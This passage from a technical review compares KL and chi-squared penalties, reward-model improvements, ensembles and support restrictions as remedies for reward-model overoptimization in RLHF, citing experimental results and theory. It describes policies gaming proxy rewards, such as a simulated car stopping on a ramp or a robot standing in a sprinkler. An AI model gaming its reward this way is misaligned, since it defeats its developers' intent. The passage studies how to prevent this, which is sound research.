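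If the comparison policy makes no response more than K times as likely as the reference policy does, an N of about K log(R/ε) is enough for best-of-N to do nearly as well as possible. Limiting the density ratio for every response is a stricter condition than requiring a small average ratio.

Their remedy samples from the chi-squared optimum, t = max(0, (U − s)/β), without changing the model's weights. The algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the cut-off s. It then draws new responses, accepts each with probability proportional to its estimated t, and returns the first one it accepts. About R/β draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because t never exceeds (R − s)/β. Sampling from the KL optimum this way can take about e^(R/β) draws.

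For a suitable β, this method matches, up to a constant, the lower bound that applies to all algorithms. It also controls the strength of the penalty separately from the amount of computation, whereas in best-of-N both depend on N. With β fixed, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but they note in a footnote that its performance may still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound.

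In their experiments, changing the reward model made a bigger difference than changing the method. They drew up to 8,192 responses per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini and measured the change in its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent, while the chi-squared method, at its best β, raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and chi-squared by 12.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did well because each answer was either right or wrong. The best policy then samples evenly among the right answers, so its largest density ratio is no greater than its average one.

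### What the 2026 analysis of general f-divergences guarantees

Wu and colleagues study training in which people keep comparing new answers from the evolving policy. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a true reward between 0 and 1 that belongs to a finite class of candidates. Their results cover KL, forward KL, and a mix of chi-squared and KL, but not chi-squared alone. Their first algorithm encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the scores of uncertain answers. Their second samples more often where a small error in the score would change the policy most. The first algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds grows like log T, and the second's shortfall after T rounds is proportional to 1/T.

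This shortfall is measured in the penalized objective, E_π[V] − β · D_f(π ‖ π₀), rather than in true reward. A policy can have no shortfall and still be barely better than the reference policy if β is large. Each divergence also defines a different objective, so a smaller shortfall under one does not imply a higher true reward. The definitions do give a way to convert the result:

E_π*[V] − E_π[V] ≤ (shortfall in the penalized objective) + β · D_f(π* ‖ π₀).

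The bound on the first term is proportional to 1/β. With β chosen to balance the two terms, the average loss of true reward shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The same rate holds for KL, so the result that KL fails at every coefficient depends on the data being fixed. If a policy drifts towards an overrated answer, new comparisons reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fresh feedback can reduce overoptimization, but they consider it too expensive in many settings.

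Measuring the penalized objective also explains why KL can look good on fixed data. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), in which the number of comparisons needed under KL is inversely proportional to the allowed shortfall in that objective and depends on a single policy's coverage. This is compatible with the counterexample above because the loss there is in true reward.

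The choice of f changes only the constants in Wu and colleagues' bounds. One constant is the largest value of 1/(t · f″(t)), which measures how strongly a change in score affects log t. It equals 1 for KL, can exceed 1 for forward KL, and is below 1 for the mixed penalty f(t) = (t − 1)² + t log t. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixed penalty has a tighter bound than KL, and it had a smaller shortfall in their simulations with ten possible answers.

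The advantage may be mostly a matter of scale. For the mixed penalty, the constant is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2t), which is close to 1 if any response has a density ratio near zero. For small departures, the mixed penalty is three times as strong as KL at the same β, because its f″(1) is 3 instead of 1. Tripling the KL coefficient would also divide KL's bound by three, so these constants provide little evidence that the mixed penalty does anything that KL with a larger β could not.

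## Experiments that change the divergence

With a gold reward model or a simulator, experimenters can measure true reward and compare penalties directly. In language models, replacing KL with chi-squared lets the policy tolerate much smaller penalty coefficients and makes results more consistent between runs, but it barely changes the best true reward. The one large difference in best true reward comes from a small gridworld.

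### Varying the KL coefficient

An early result favours the critics, although it concerns only KL. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then trained a language model against a proxy and tracked the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting model.

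In the experiments that varied the KL coefficient, all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A larger coefficient only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, as stopping an unpenalized run early would. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no more gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was error in the proxy.

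The curve fitted to the gold reward in reinforcement learning is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. On this curve, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

This fits the objection, since the coefficient changed where training stopped but not the best reachable gold reward. However, Gao and colleagues did not try another divergence, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

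The tail of the error distribution in these experiments is unknown. If the true reward and the error were independent and both normally distributed, gold reward would keep rising with proxy reward. Gold reward fell instead, so the errors must have had another distribution or depended on the true reward, but the experiments don't show which.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N selection for a similar improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward. Comparing chi-squared with KL at equal KL divergence could mislead for the same reason.

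### Chi-squared against KL in a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five tasks, including RLHF. For RLHF, they trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against a reward model with 70 million, and used one with 8 billion as the gold reward model. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty and five random seeds for each coefficient. The reference policy's gold reward was 16.37. Without a penalty, the median fell to 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.80 across seeds.

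| Coefficient | Gold reward, chi-squared | Gold reward, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |

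The overoptimization threshold moved by a factor of about 30. At the smallest coefficient, both penalties gave roughly the same result as no penalty, as the critics would expect.

The best gold reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a difference too small to show that chi-squared can reach a higher true reward. With both penalties, gold reward peaked just before it collapsed, and the coefficients tested were about a factor of three apart, so a finer search could change the gap. The strongest penalties should have kept gold reward at the reference level of 16.37, but it ended up to 0.24 lower. Some part of the training procedure therefore shifted the scores by more than the gap between the penalties.

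Chi-squared beat the reference policy over coefficients spanning a factor of 100, compared with a factor of about three for KL. It also kept at least half of its largest gain across a factor of ten, which KL managed at only one coefficient. All of this extra range was at stronger penalties, so a developer who sets the penalty too strong loses less with chi-squared. Weakening the penalty slightly from its best coefficient was no safer than with KL, since dividing that coefficient by three took the policy below the reference level in both cases.

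Laidlaw and colleagues also had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, compare answers from the trained models with answers from the reference policy. At the best coefficients, the median win rate was 52.8 per cent with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with KL. The five chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 per cent, and the KL runs from 11.9 to 53.8 per cent. The best runs were almost equal, but one of the five KL runs failed badly. This favours chi-squared even if the highest achievable reward is the same, because a developer who cannot observe true reward may not notice which run has failed.

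The way the experiment computed the penalties may have put KL at a disadvantage. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues added one of these terms to the training loss, with λ as the coefficient:

KL: λ(log t + 1/t − 1)

chi-squared: λ(t + 1/t − 2).

Averaged over the policy's responses, each term equals λ times the intended divergence. However, training follows gradients, and the gradient of an average also depends on how the probabilities of the samples change. If the program treats the sampled responses as fixed, as programs usually do with a loss term, it leaves out this dependence, and differentiating the KL term gives λ(1 − 1/t) times the gradient of log π. Leaving λ aside, the first part averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, and the second part averages to the gradient of forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π). The same calculation for the other term gives the gradient of half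 of chi-squared plus forward KL.

Forward KL barely penalizes very large density ratios. If the program used forward KL, the experiment compared chi-squared with a penalty that is weaker against rare responses than the usual KL penalty, and some of the difference in the table could come from the implementation.

Laidlaw and colleagues verified that proxy and true rewards were correlated under the reference policy, but their experiment did not measure the tail limit. One cannot tell from a correlation how heavy the error tail is.

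### Four simulated tasks

The other four tasks involve many steps, so a penalty on the occupancy measure differs from a penalty on the probabilities of individual actions:

- In the traffic task, the policy controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy reward is a high average speed. Without a penalty, a car learns to stop on the ramp so that highway traffic can flow freely.
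- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost.
- In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward measures the patient's health, whereas the proxy reward puts the cost of insulin first.
- In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. It also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to have water.

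The next table gives each penalty's median true reward at its best coefficient. An occupancy penalty can compare states alone or state-action pairs, and the table uses whichever did better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
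| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 |

The summary table by Laidlaw and colleagues lists 7.07 as the best value for KL occupancy penalties in the gridworld, but their full results include 7.62 at another coefficient.

Most of the improvement comes from applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions. In the glucose task, making this change with the KL penalty raised true reward by 24.5 thousand, and then switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3 thousand. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

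KL did slightly better than chi-squared in three of the four tasks when the penalty applied to actions, but chi-squared did better in three when it applied to occupancy. Of those three occupancy results, only the gridworld gap was large compared with the differences between seeds. The gridworld result is therefore the clearest evidence that changing the divergence can raise the best reachable true reward. In the pandemic task, neither penalty came close to the −2.65 that a policy trained on the true reward achieved.

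Switching to occupancy changes nothing for chatbots that respond to a single prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter as developers train language models to use tools and hold longer conversations.

Laidlaw and colleagues also conclude that chi-squared tends to be less sensitive to the choice of coefficient, but their full results only partly support this. The following table shows the factor by which the coefficient had to be reduced from its best value, among the values tested, before median true reward fell below the reference level. It uses the better occupancy penalty for each simulated task.

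| Task | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 2 |
| Pandemic | 20 | 20 |
| Glucose | 4 | 5 |
| Gridworld | 10 | 2 |
| Language model | 3 | 3 |

Chi-squared had a clearly larger margin in the gridworld, a slightly larger one in traffic and no real advantage elsewhere. The factors are only roughly comparable because the occupancy version of chi-squared multiplies the coefficient by the square root of the divergence.

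In all five tasks, the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best coefficient, which a developer cannot do. This gives both penalties an unrealistic advantage. If anything, it favoured KL in the simulated tasks, where they tried 13 or 14 coefficients for KL and seven for chi-squared.

The results suggest a way to choose a chi-squared coefficient without observing true reward. In all four simulated tasks, the better chi-squared occupancy penalty worked best at 0.2 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a developer could have tuned it in one simulator and used the same multiple in the others. For KL, the best multiple ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. The chi-squared rule would have failed in the language-model task, where the best multiple was about 0.001. However, that task used the divergence itself, while the simulated tasks used its square root, so the multiples need not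 agree.

These experiments don't test the heavy-tail theorems against KL, which concern rare outcomes with enormous proxy rewards. Neither the traffic task nor the gridworld has such outcomes. The traffic task does have an extreme error, but it comes from the true reward. The proxy, average speed, cannot exceed the cars' top speed, while the commute of a driver stuck on the ramp can grow without limit.

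### Changing the divergence in direct preference optimization

DPO trains directly on comparisons, so experimenters can change the divergence by changing one function in the loss. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives versions for forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a family of α-divergences between forward KL and the usual reverse KL. The derivation requires every response to keep a nonzero probability, which excludes chi-squared.

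In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured its agreement with those judgements and the diversity of its responses.

| Divergence | Accuracy (per cent) | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2 | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 |
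| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 |

KL had the highest accuracy and the least diverse responses. This is weak evidence about whether chi-squared would help, because every alternative in the table penalizes very large density ratios less than KL does. Wang and colleagues were also more interested in diversity than in overoptimization. In a separate experiment on film reviews, they used PPO with the ground-truth reward, so the policy had no reward error to exploit. Neither experiment measured any of the three quantities in this dispute.

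In that experiment, training did become unstable when Wang and colleagues subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward. These penalties fluctuated much more than the usual KL penalty, which made it hard for PPO to learn to predict future reward. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term worked better.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO, which uses a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence as its penalty, with ordinary DPO on a summarization task. They started both methods from the same model with about a billion parameters and trained each with three seeds. GPT-4o compared the summaries with those of a fixed baseline. The standard setting for DPO is β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the data). The other settings in the table train for longer or use a weaker penalty.

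| β | Epochs | Win rate, χPO (per cent) | Win rate, DPO (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. With longer training or a smaller coefficient, DPO gets much worse and χPO does not, apart from a drop after four epochs at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two coefficients in their table differ by a factor of ten.

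DPO and χPO behave very differently when the coefficient β is small. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. If the rejected response keeps its original probability, then at β = 0.005 DPO must make the preferred response e^200 times more likely, while χPO must make it only about 196 times more likely. For most responses, an e^200-fold increase would push the probability above one, so DPO has to lower the rejected response's probability instead.

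Several research groups have observed DPO lowering the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. The probability it removes can go to responses that nobody has judged. In Huang and colleagues' example with one safe answer and two rare ones, DPO with a small β lowers the probability of every response in the data, whereas χPO makes the safe answer more likely.

The table does not refute the objection. The highest win rates are almost equal, so the test found no difference in the best reachable true reward. χPO did work at smaller coefficients and for longer training, but the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, about twice as strong for small departures from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues confirmed that χPO stayed much closer to that policy in KL divergence at equal β. They did not report DPO results for coefficients above 0.05, so DPO with a stronger penalty might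 also have worked for four epochs.

Training repeatedly on the same comparisons can also cause ordinary overfitting, which looks the same as overoptimization in a win rate. The tail of the reward error is again unknown, because the experiment had no separate reward model with errors to measure.

### Errors in estimating the density ratio

The theory assumes that the density ratio is known. For a language model, the training program can calculate it from the probabilities of a response under both policies. For an occupancy measure, the ratio usually can't be calculated, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it.

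A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish states and actions visited by the current policy from those visited by the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log t. In each round, the program collected behaviour from both policies, updated the discriminator, subtracted the estimated penalty from the proxy reward and updated the policy.

An error in the discriminator's output distorts the chi-squared estimate much more than the KL estimate. If the true ratio is 1,000 but the output corresponds to a ratio of 100, the KL contribution drops by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, while the chi-squared contribution drops by 90 per cent.

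The discriminator's estimates are least reliable for the states where chi-squared should give the most protection. Training on the glucose task used batches of 100,000 steps, so a state that the reference policy visits once in ten million steps would appear in only about one batch in a hundred. In the other batches, the discriminator must extrapolate from states it has seen. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output matched the exact ratio well in the glucose task, but they checked only one trained policy on that one task.

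The strongest occupancy penalties in that task should have kept true reward near the reference level of −72.6 thousand, but it fell to about −113 thousand with chi-squared and −119 thousand with KL. The strongest action penalties, which need no discriminator, ended at about −75 thousand and −89 thousand. Estimation error could plausibly explain the difference, though the experiment did not isolate it.

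Chi-squared also needed numerical safeguards. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty at each step, because training crashed without a cap, and discarded the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values when they estimated the divergence. The cap weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the penalty stops growing once it reaches the cap, however rare a state is under the reference policy. A large enough proxy reward will then outweigh the penalty, so in theory a capped penalty fails against unbounded errors, as total variation does. In the four simulated tasks, making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results, which suggests that extremely large ratios had little influence on them.

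A chi-squared penalty may be hard to estimate from samples even when the program can compute every ratio exactly. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5 per cent more likely, the density ratio of the whole response is about 17,000, but its logarithm is only 9.8. A few long responses can therefore dominate the chi-squared estimate for a batch while barely affecting the KL estimate.

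Liu and colleagues keep chi-squared but change the objective, and they also identify accurate estimates of occupancy as pivotal for robustness. Their method maximizes the worst-case bound on the true gain that they derived. In standard-deviation units, the resulting penalty is

(√(1 − r²)/r) · √(χ² − G²),

where r is the correlation and G is the gain in proxy reward. The penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is √(1 − r²) · √χ² in the same units. At r = 0.3, the coefficients are 3.2 and 0.95, so the new method is much more cautious about a weak proxy unless G² is close to χ². At r = 0.9, they are 0.48 and 0.44.

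In five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method, and higher and more consistent average reward over a wide range of correlations. The advantage in worst-case return is unsurprising because their method maximizes that quantity, which is a pessimistic version of the best reachable true reward. Both methods use chi-squared, so comparing them cannot show whether chi-squared is better than KL. The correlation also does not determine the tail of the error distribution.

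Poor estimates of the divergence could be most dangerous in states that the reference policy never visits, because the guarantees do not cover those states. An exact chi-squared penalty would be infinite there and keep the policy out, but a discriminator gives a finite estimate, so the policy may still enter such a state if the proxy reward is high enough.

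## Experiments that change the reward model

In experiments, better reward models raised the highest true reward that training could reach, while adjusting the KL coefficient in the same setting did not. This partly supports critics of chi-squared, who say that developers would gain more from a better reward model than from a better penalty. But how much a better reward model helps depends on the penalty, and the experiments don't compare reward models under both KL and chi-squared penalties.

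### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, without a KL penalty. With a larger reward model, gold reward rose further and peaked at a greater KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. They used the same value of a for every reward model, so the larger models differed only in having a smaller b. They show the fitted values only in graphs, but invented values illustrate how sensitive the peak is to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold reward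 there from 1.8 to 3.1.

For best-of-N selection, the fitted curve is d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). If a stayed the same, halving b would double the height of the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs. In practice, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger reward model produced a better curve of gold-standard reward against KL divergence, while a larger KL coefficient only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. This is the best evidence for critics who think that changing the divergence only moves the point where overoptimization begins. However, the study varied the KL coefficient and did not test another divergence, and its reward models covered a thousandfold range of sizes.

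More data also helped, but only if it was new. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, whereas a single pass through 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially. The reward models' average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684 with the repeated data and 0.655 with the larger dataset, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

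Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether their accuracy came from model size or training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds, developers can estimate a reward model's robustness from its held-out loss before training a policy on it. Very rare, extreme errors would make such estimates unreliable, because they hardly affect the average loss.

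Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

The fitted curve also gives a prediction for developers who collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

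d(a − b log d + b log k).

The maximum gold reward is then k times as large as with one round. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

All these experiments use the gold reward model's scores as the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble each other, so a proxy's scores could match a gold reward model's more closely than they would match human judgments.

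### A pessimistic reward model

A reward model can also improve without getting larger. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which trains a reward model to avoid high scores that the data do not require.

PET starts from an ordinary reward model. In each round, the program draws 64 responses to a prompt from a model trained on human-written examples and selects the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

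(average score of selected responses − average score of reference responses) + 10 · (prediction loss on human comparisons).

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that the selection currently favours. The second part stops the reward model from lowering scores that are needed to explain people's choices. A response therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

This kind of training is usually unstable because a policy and a reward model are trained against each other. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because ranking the N responses by the reward model's own scores already selects for the highest average score that any scoring rule could achieve under that model, so the program does not need to train an opposing policy.

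Xu and colleagues then trained policies to summarize texts, using PPO with and without a KL penalty. All the policies and reward models had about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each policy's summaries were better than ones written by people. The starting model won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (per cent) | KL divergence from the reference policy |
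|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty lowered performance by 33 percentage points with the ordinary reward model but raised it by almost 5 with the pessimistic one. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need to weaken the penalty to benefit.

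But the best result with each reward model was almost the same, at 40.2 and 40.8 per cent, and the table has no margins of error. Either a KL penalty or a pessimistic reward model was enough to get nearly all of the benefit in this experiment. The experiment compared only one penalty setting with none, so a weak KL penalty might have worked even better with the pessimistic model.

The last row of the table is a problem for chi-squared as well as for KL. The KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), so a policy with a KL divergence of 114 has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^114 − 1, a number with 50 digits. Any chi-squared penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee would rule this policy out, even though its summaries were as good as those of the policy that stayed close to the reference.

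Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method that requires no KL penalty, but it does not cover this policy. They show that best-of-N selection with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as best-of-N selection with any other reward, provided that the data cover the responses the other reward would select and that the reward model can represent the true reward. Best-of-64 selection has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, far below 114. The theory therefore does not explain the experimental success of unpenalized PPO.

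The pessimistic reward model also improved best-of-N selection. As N rose from 16 to 128, the win rate with the ordinary reward model rose from 28.4 to 34.2 per cent, while with the pessimistic model it was between 36.6 and 39.2 per cent. The ordinary model showed no sign of overoptimization over this range, so some of the benefit of PET may come from scoring typical responses more accurately, not only from protection against extreme ones.

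Xu and colleagues also tested χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty, on the summaries and on a second task, in which a model continued film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that had generated the training preferences for that task also scored the results, so the true reward was available.

| Method | Summaries, win rate (per cent) | Film reviews, positive sentiment (per cent) |
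|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| PPO with a pessimistic reward and no penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Xu and colleagues found that adding a chi-squared penalty to DPO (χPO) made little difference on summaries and lowered the score on reviews. Changing the reward model and dropping the penalty raised the review score by 6.5 points. This supports the critics, though the test of χPO was limited. The original code was unavailable, so Xu and colleagues wrote their own version and took its settings from a paper on another experiment. They also tried Huang and colleagues' chi-squared sampling method, but with 64 samples instead of 8,192. It did badly, and they left it out because they thought the small sample was probably to blame.

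### Training only where the reward model has data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues kept the reward model's scores but stopped the policy from using them where the reward model had no relevant data.

Dai and colleagues use a reward model with two outputs. One scores a response, and the other predicts the next token in text like the reward model's training data. If the second output gives a token almost no probability, the method treats that token as unsupported. PPO uses another network, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow from each token. Dai and colleagues train the critic to give every unsupported token the lowest possible value, but they do not alter its other estimates. The policy then learns to avoid unsupported tokens, however high the reward model would score the finished response.

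They tested whether this distinction identifies the reward model's mistakes. They paired responses from training runs with responses from the starting model and measured how often the proxy and gold reward models preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.9 per cent of pairs with only supported tokens and 58.1 per cent of pairs with unsupported tokens; guessing would give 50 per cent. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as ordinary training went on.

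In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to provide the gold reward. With the new method, gold reward kept rising throughout training for all three proxies, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. They also ran the KL penalty at several coefficients. Gold reward under the new method was still rising at KL divergences well beyond where the KL-penalized policies had begun to get worse.

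The result counts against distance penalties in general because distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. A response that is rare under the reference policy may still resemble many responses in the reward model's data, while a fairly common one may resemble none of them. KL and chi-squared penalties treat two responses with the same density ratio and score alike, even if only one resembles the reward model's data.

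The theory behind χPO avoids this difficulty by assuming that both answers in every comparison come from the reference policy, so that distance from the reference policy is the same as distance from the data. Dai and colleagues' experiment used comparisons from a separate public dataset, as people often do in practice.

However, the new method is itself a form of regularization. Like a hard limit, it applies no penalty inside the supported region and a large one outside it. It left the reward model about as accurate as a standard one, so the experiment shows that a better restriction on the policy can prevent overoptimization without a more accurate reward model, which is the opposite of what the critics claim.

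The objection about weak penalties applies here too. A neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues had to choose a small cut-off below which a token counts as unsupported. With a cut-off of zero, every token would count as supported and the method would reduce to ordinary PPO.

Errors within the supported region also remain. The proxy was wrong on a quarter of the supported pairs, and flattery or padding can consist entirely of familiar words. Dai and colleagues prove only that their method reaches the supported policy that is best under the proxy reward. Their pseudocode also keeps the usual KL penalty, so the restriction may not be solely responsible for their results.

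One alternative they tested was a limit on the proxy reward itself. They first trained without a penalty to find the proxy score at which gold reward began to fall, then trained new policies to stay near a cautious version of that score. The proxy reward stayed there, but the gold reward kept changing. Policies with the same proxy score can therefore differ in quality, even when the experimenters use the gold reward to choose the limit.

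### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. Dai and colleagues used four models and tried two methods. One took the lowest score, so that a response would be overrated only if all four models overrated it. The other took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. Neither method reliably prevented overoptimization.

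The likely reason is that the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If four reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the error of their average score has variance 0.85σ². Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.8σ². Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement doesn't help either if all the models overrate the same response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this happens on responses unlike the training data, where all the models have to extrapolate.

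Liu and colleagues found something similar in the language-model task that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Training on an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy. It also gave a lower worst-case reward than their max-min method, which maximizes worst-case reward directly and uses a chi-squared penalty with a single proxy. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking.

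This is evidence against relying on the reward model alone, but an ensemble is only one way to improve a reward model, and a weak one if its members share their errors. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models and new data helped much more consistently. Liu and colleagues treat their method as compatible with improving the reward model, since a developer could use an ensemble or another improved reward model as the proxy.

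### Can the experiments rank the two remedies?

An experiment to find out whether the reward model or the divergence matters more would need to vary both in the same setting. It would train policies against several reward models, using KL and chi-squared penalties at a range of coefficients, and measure true reward in every case. None of these studies does all of this, but three do part of it.

The summarization experiment by Xu and colleagues varies both the reward model and the KL penalty. Switching to the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate by 33.6 points without a KL penalty but lowered it by 4.2 points with one. The average effect of the switch across the two penalty settings was a gain of 14.7 points, and the average effect of adding the penalty across the two reward models was a gain of 14.1 points. Neither average describes what a developer would see in a particular setup.

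Dai and colleagues tested each training method with three sizes of proxy reward model. Their own method gave the highest gold reward with all three, so its advantage did not depend on one particular reward model. They did not test a chi-squared penalty.

The mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues included chi-squared but compared it with best-of-N selection, not with a KL penalty. The reward model mattered more there than the choice of method, and chi-squared helped with the weakest reward model but not with the largest.

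One would expect this pattern if the damage depends on the reward model's error multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. When either factor is small, reducing the other achieves little. The effect of a new penalty therefore depends on the reward model used, so a result from one study may not hold for a reward model of different quality.

Comparing the sizes of effects across studies is even less informative. Gao and colleagues rescaled gold reward so that the starting policy scores zero, whereas the starting policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment scores 16.37 on a different scale. Win rates depend on the judge and on the summaries used for comparison. The amount of optimization also differs, and there is more damage for a penalty to prevent in a longer run.

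Even with a common measure of true reward, there would be no common unit for the size of a change to the reward model and a change to the penalty. Making a reward model a thousand times larger is a much bigger change than replacing one function in the training objective, and it costs far more. An experimenter could make either remedy look better by testing a wider range of it. A fair comparison would have to fix the budget, for example by testing whether a developer should spend it on more preference comparisons or on a search over penalties and coefficients.

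## Measured reward tails and the penalties used in practice

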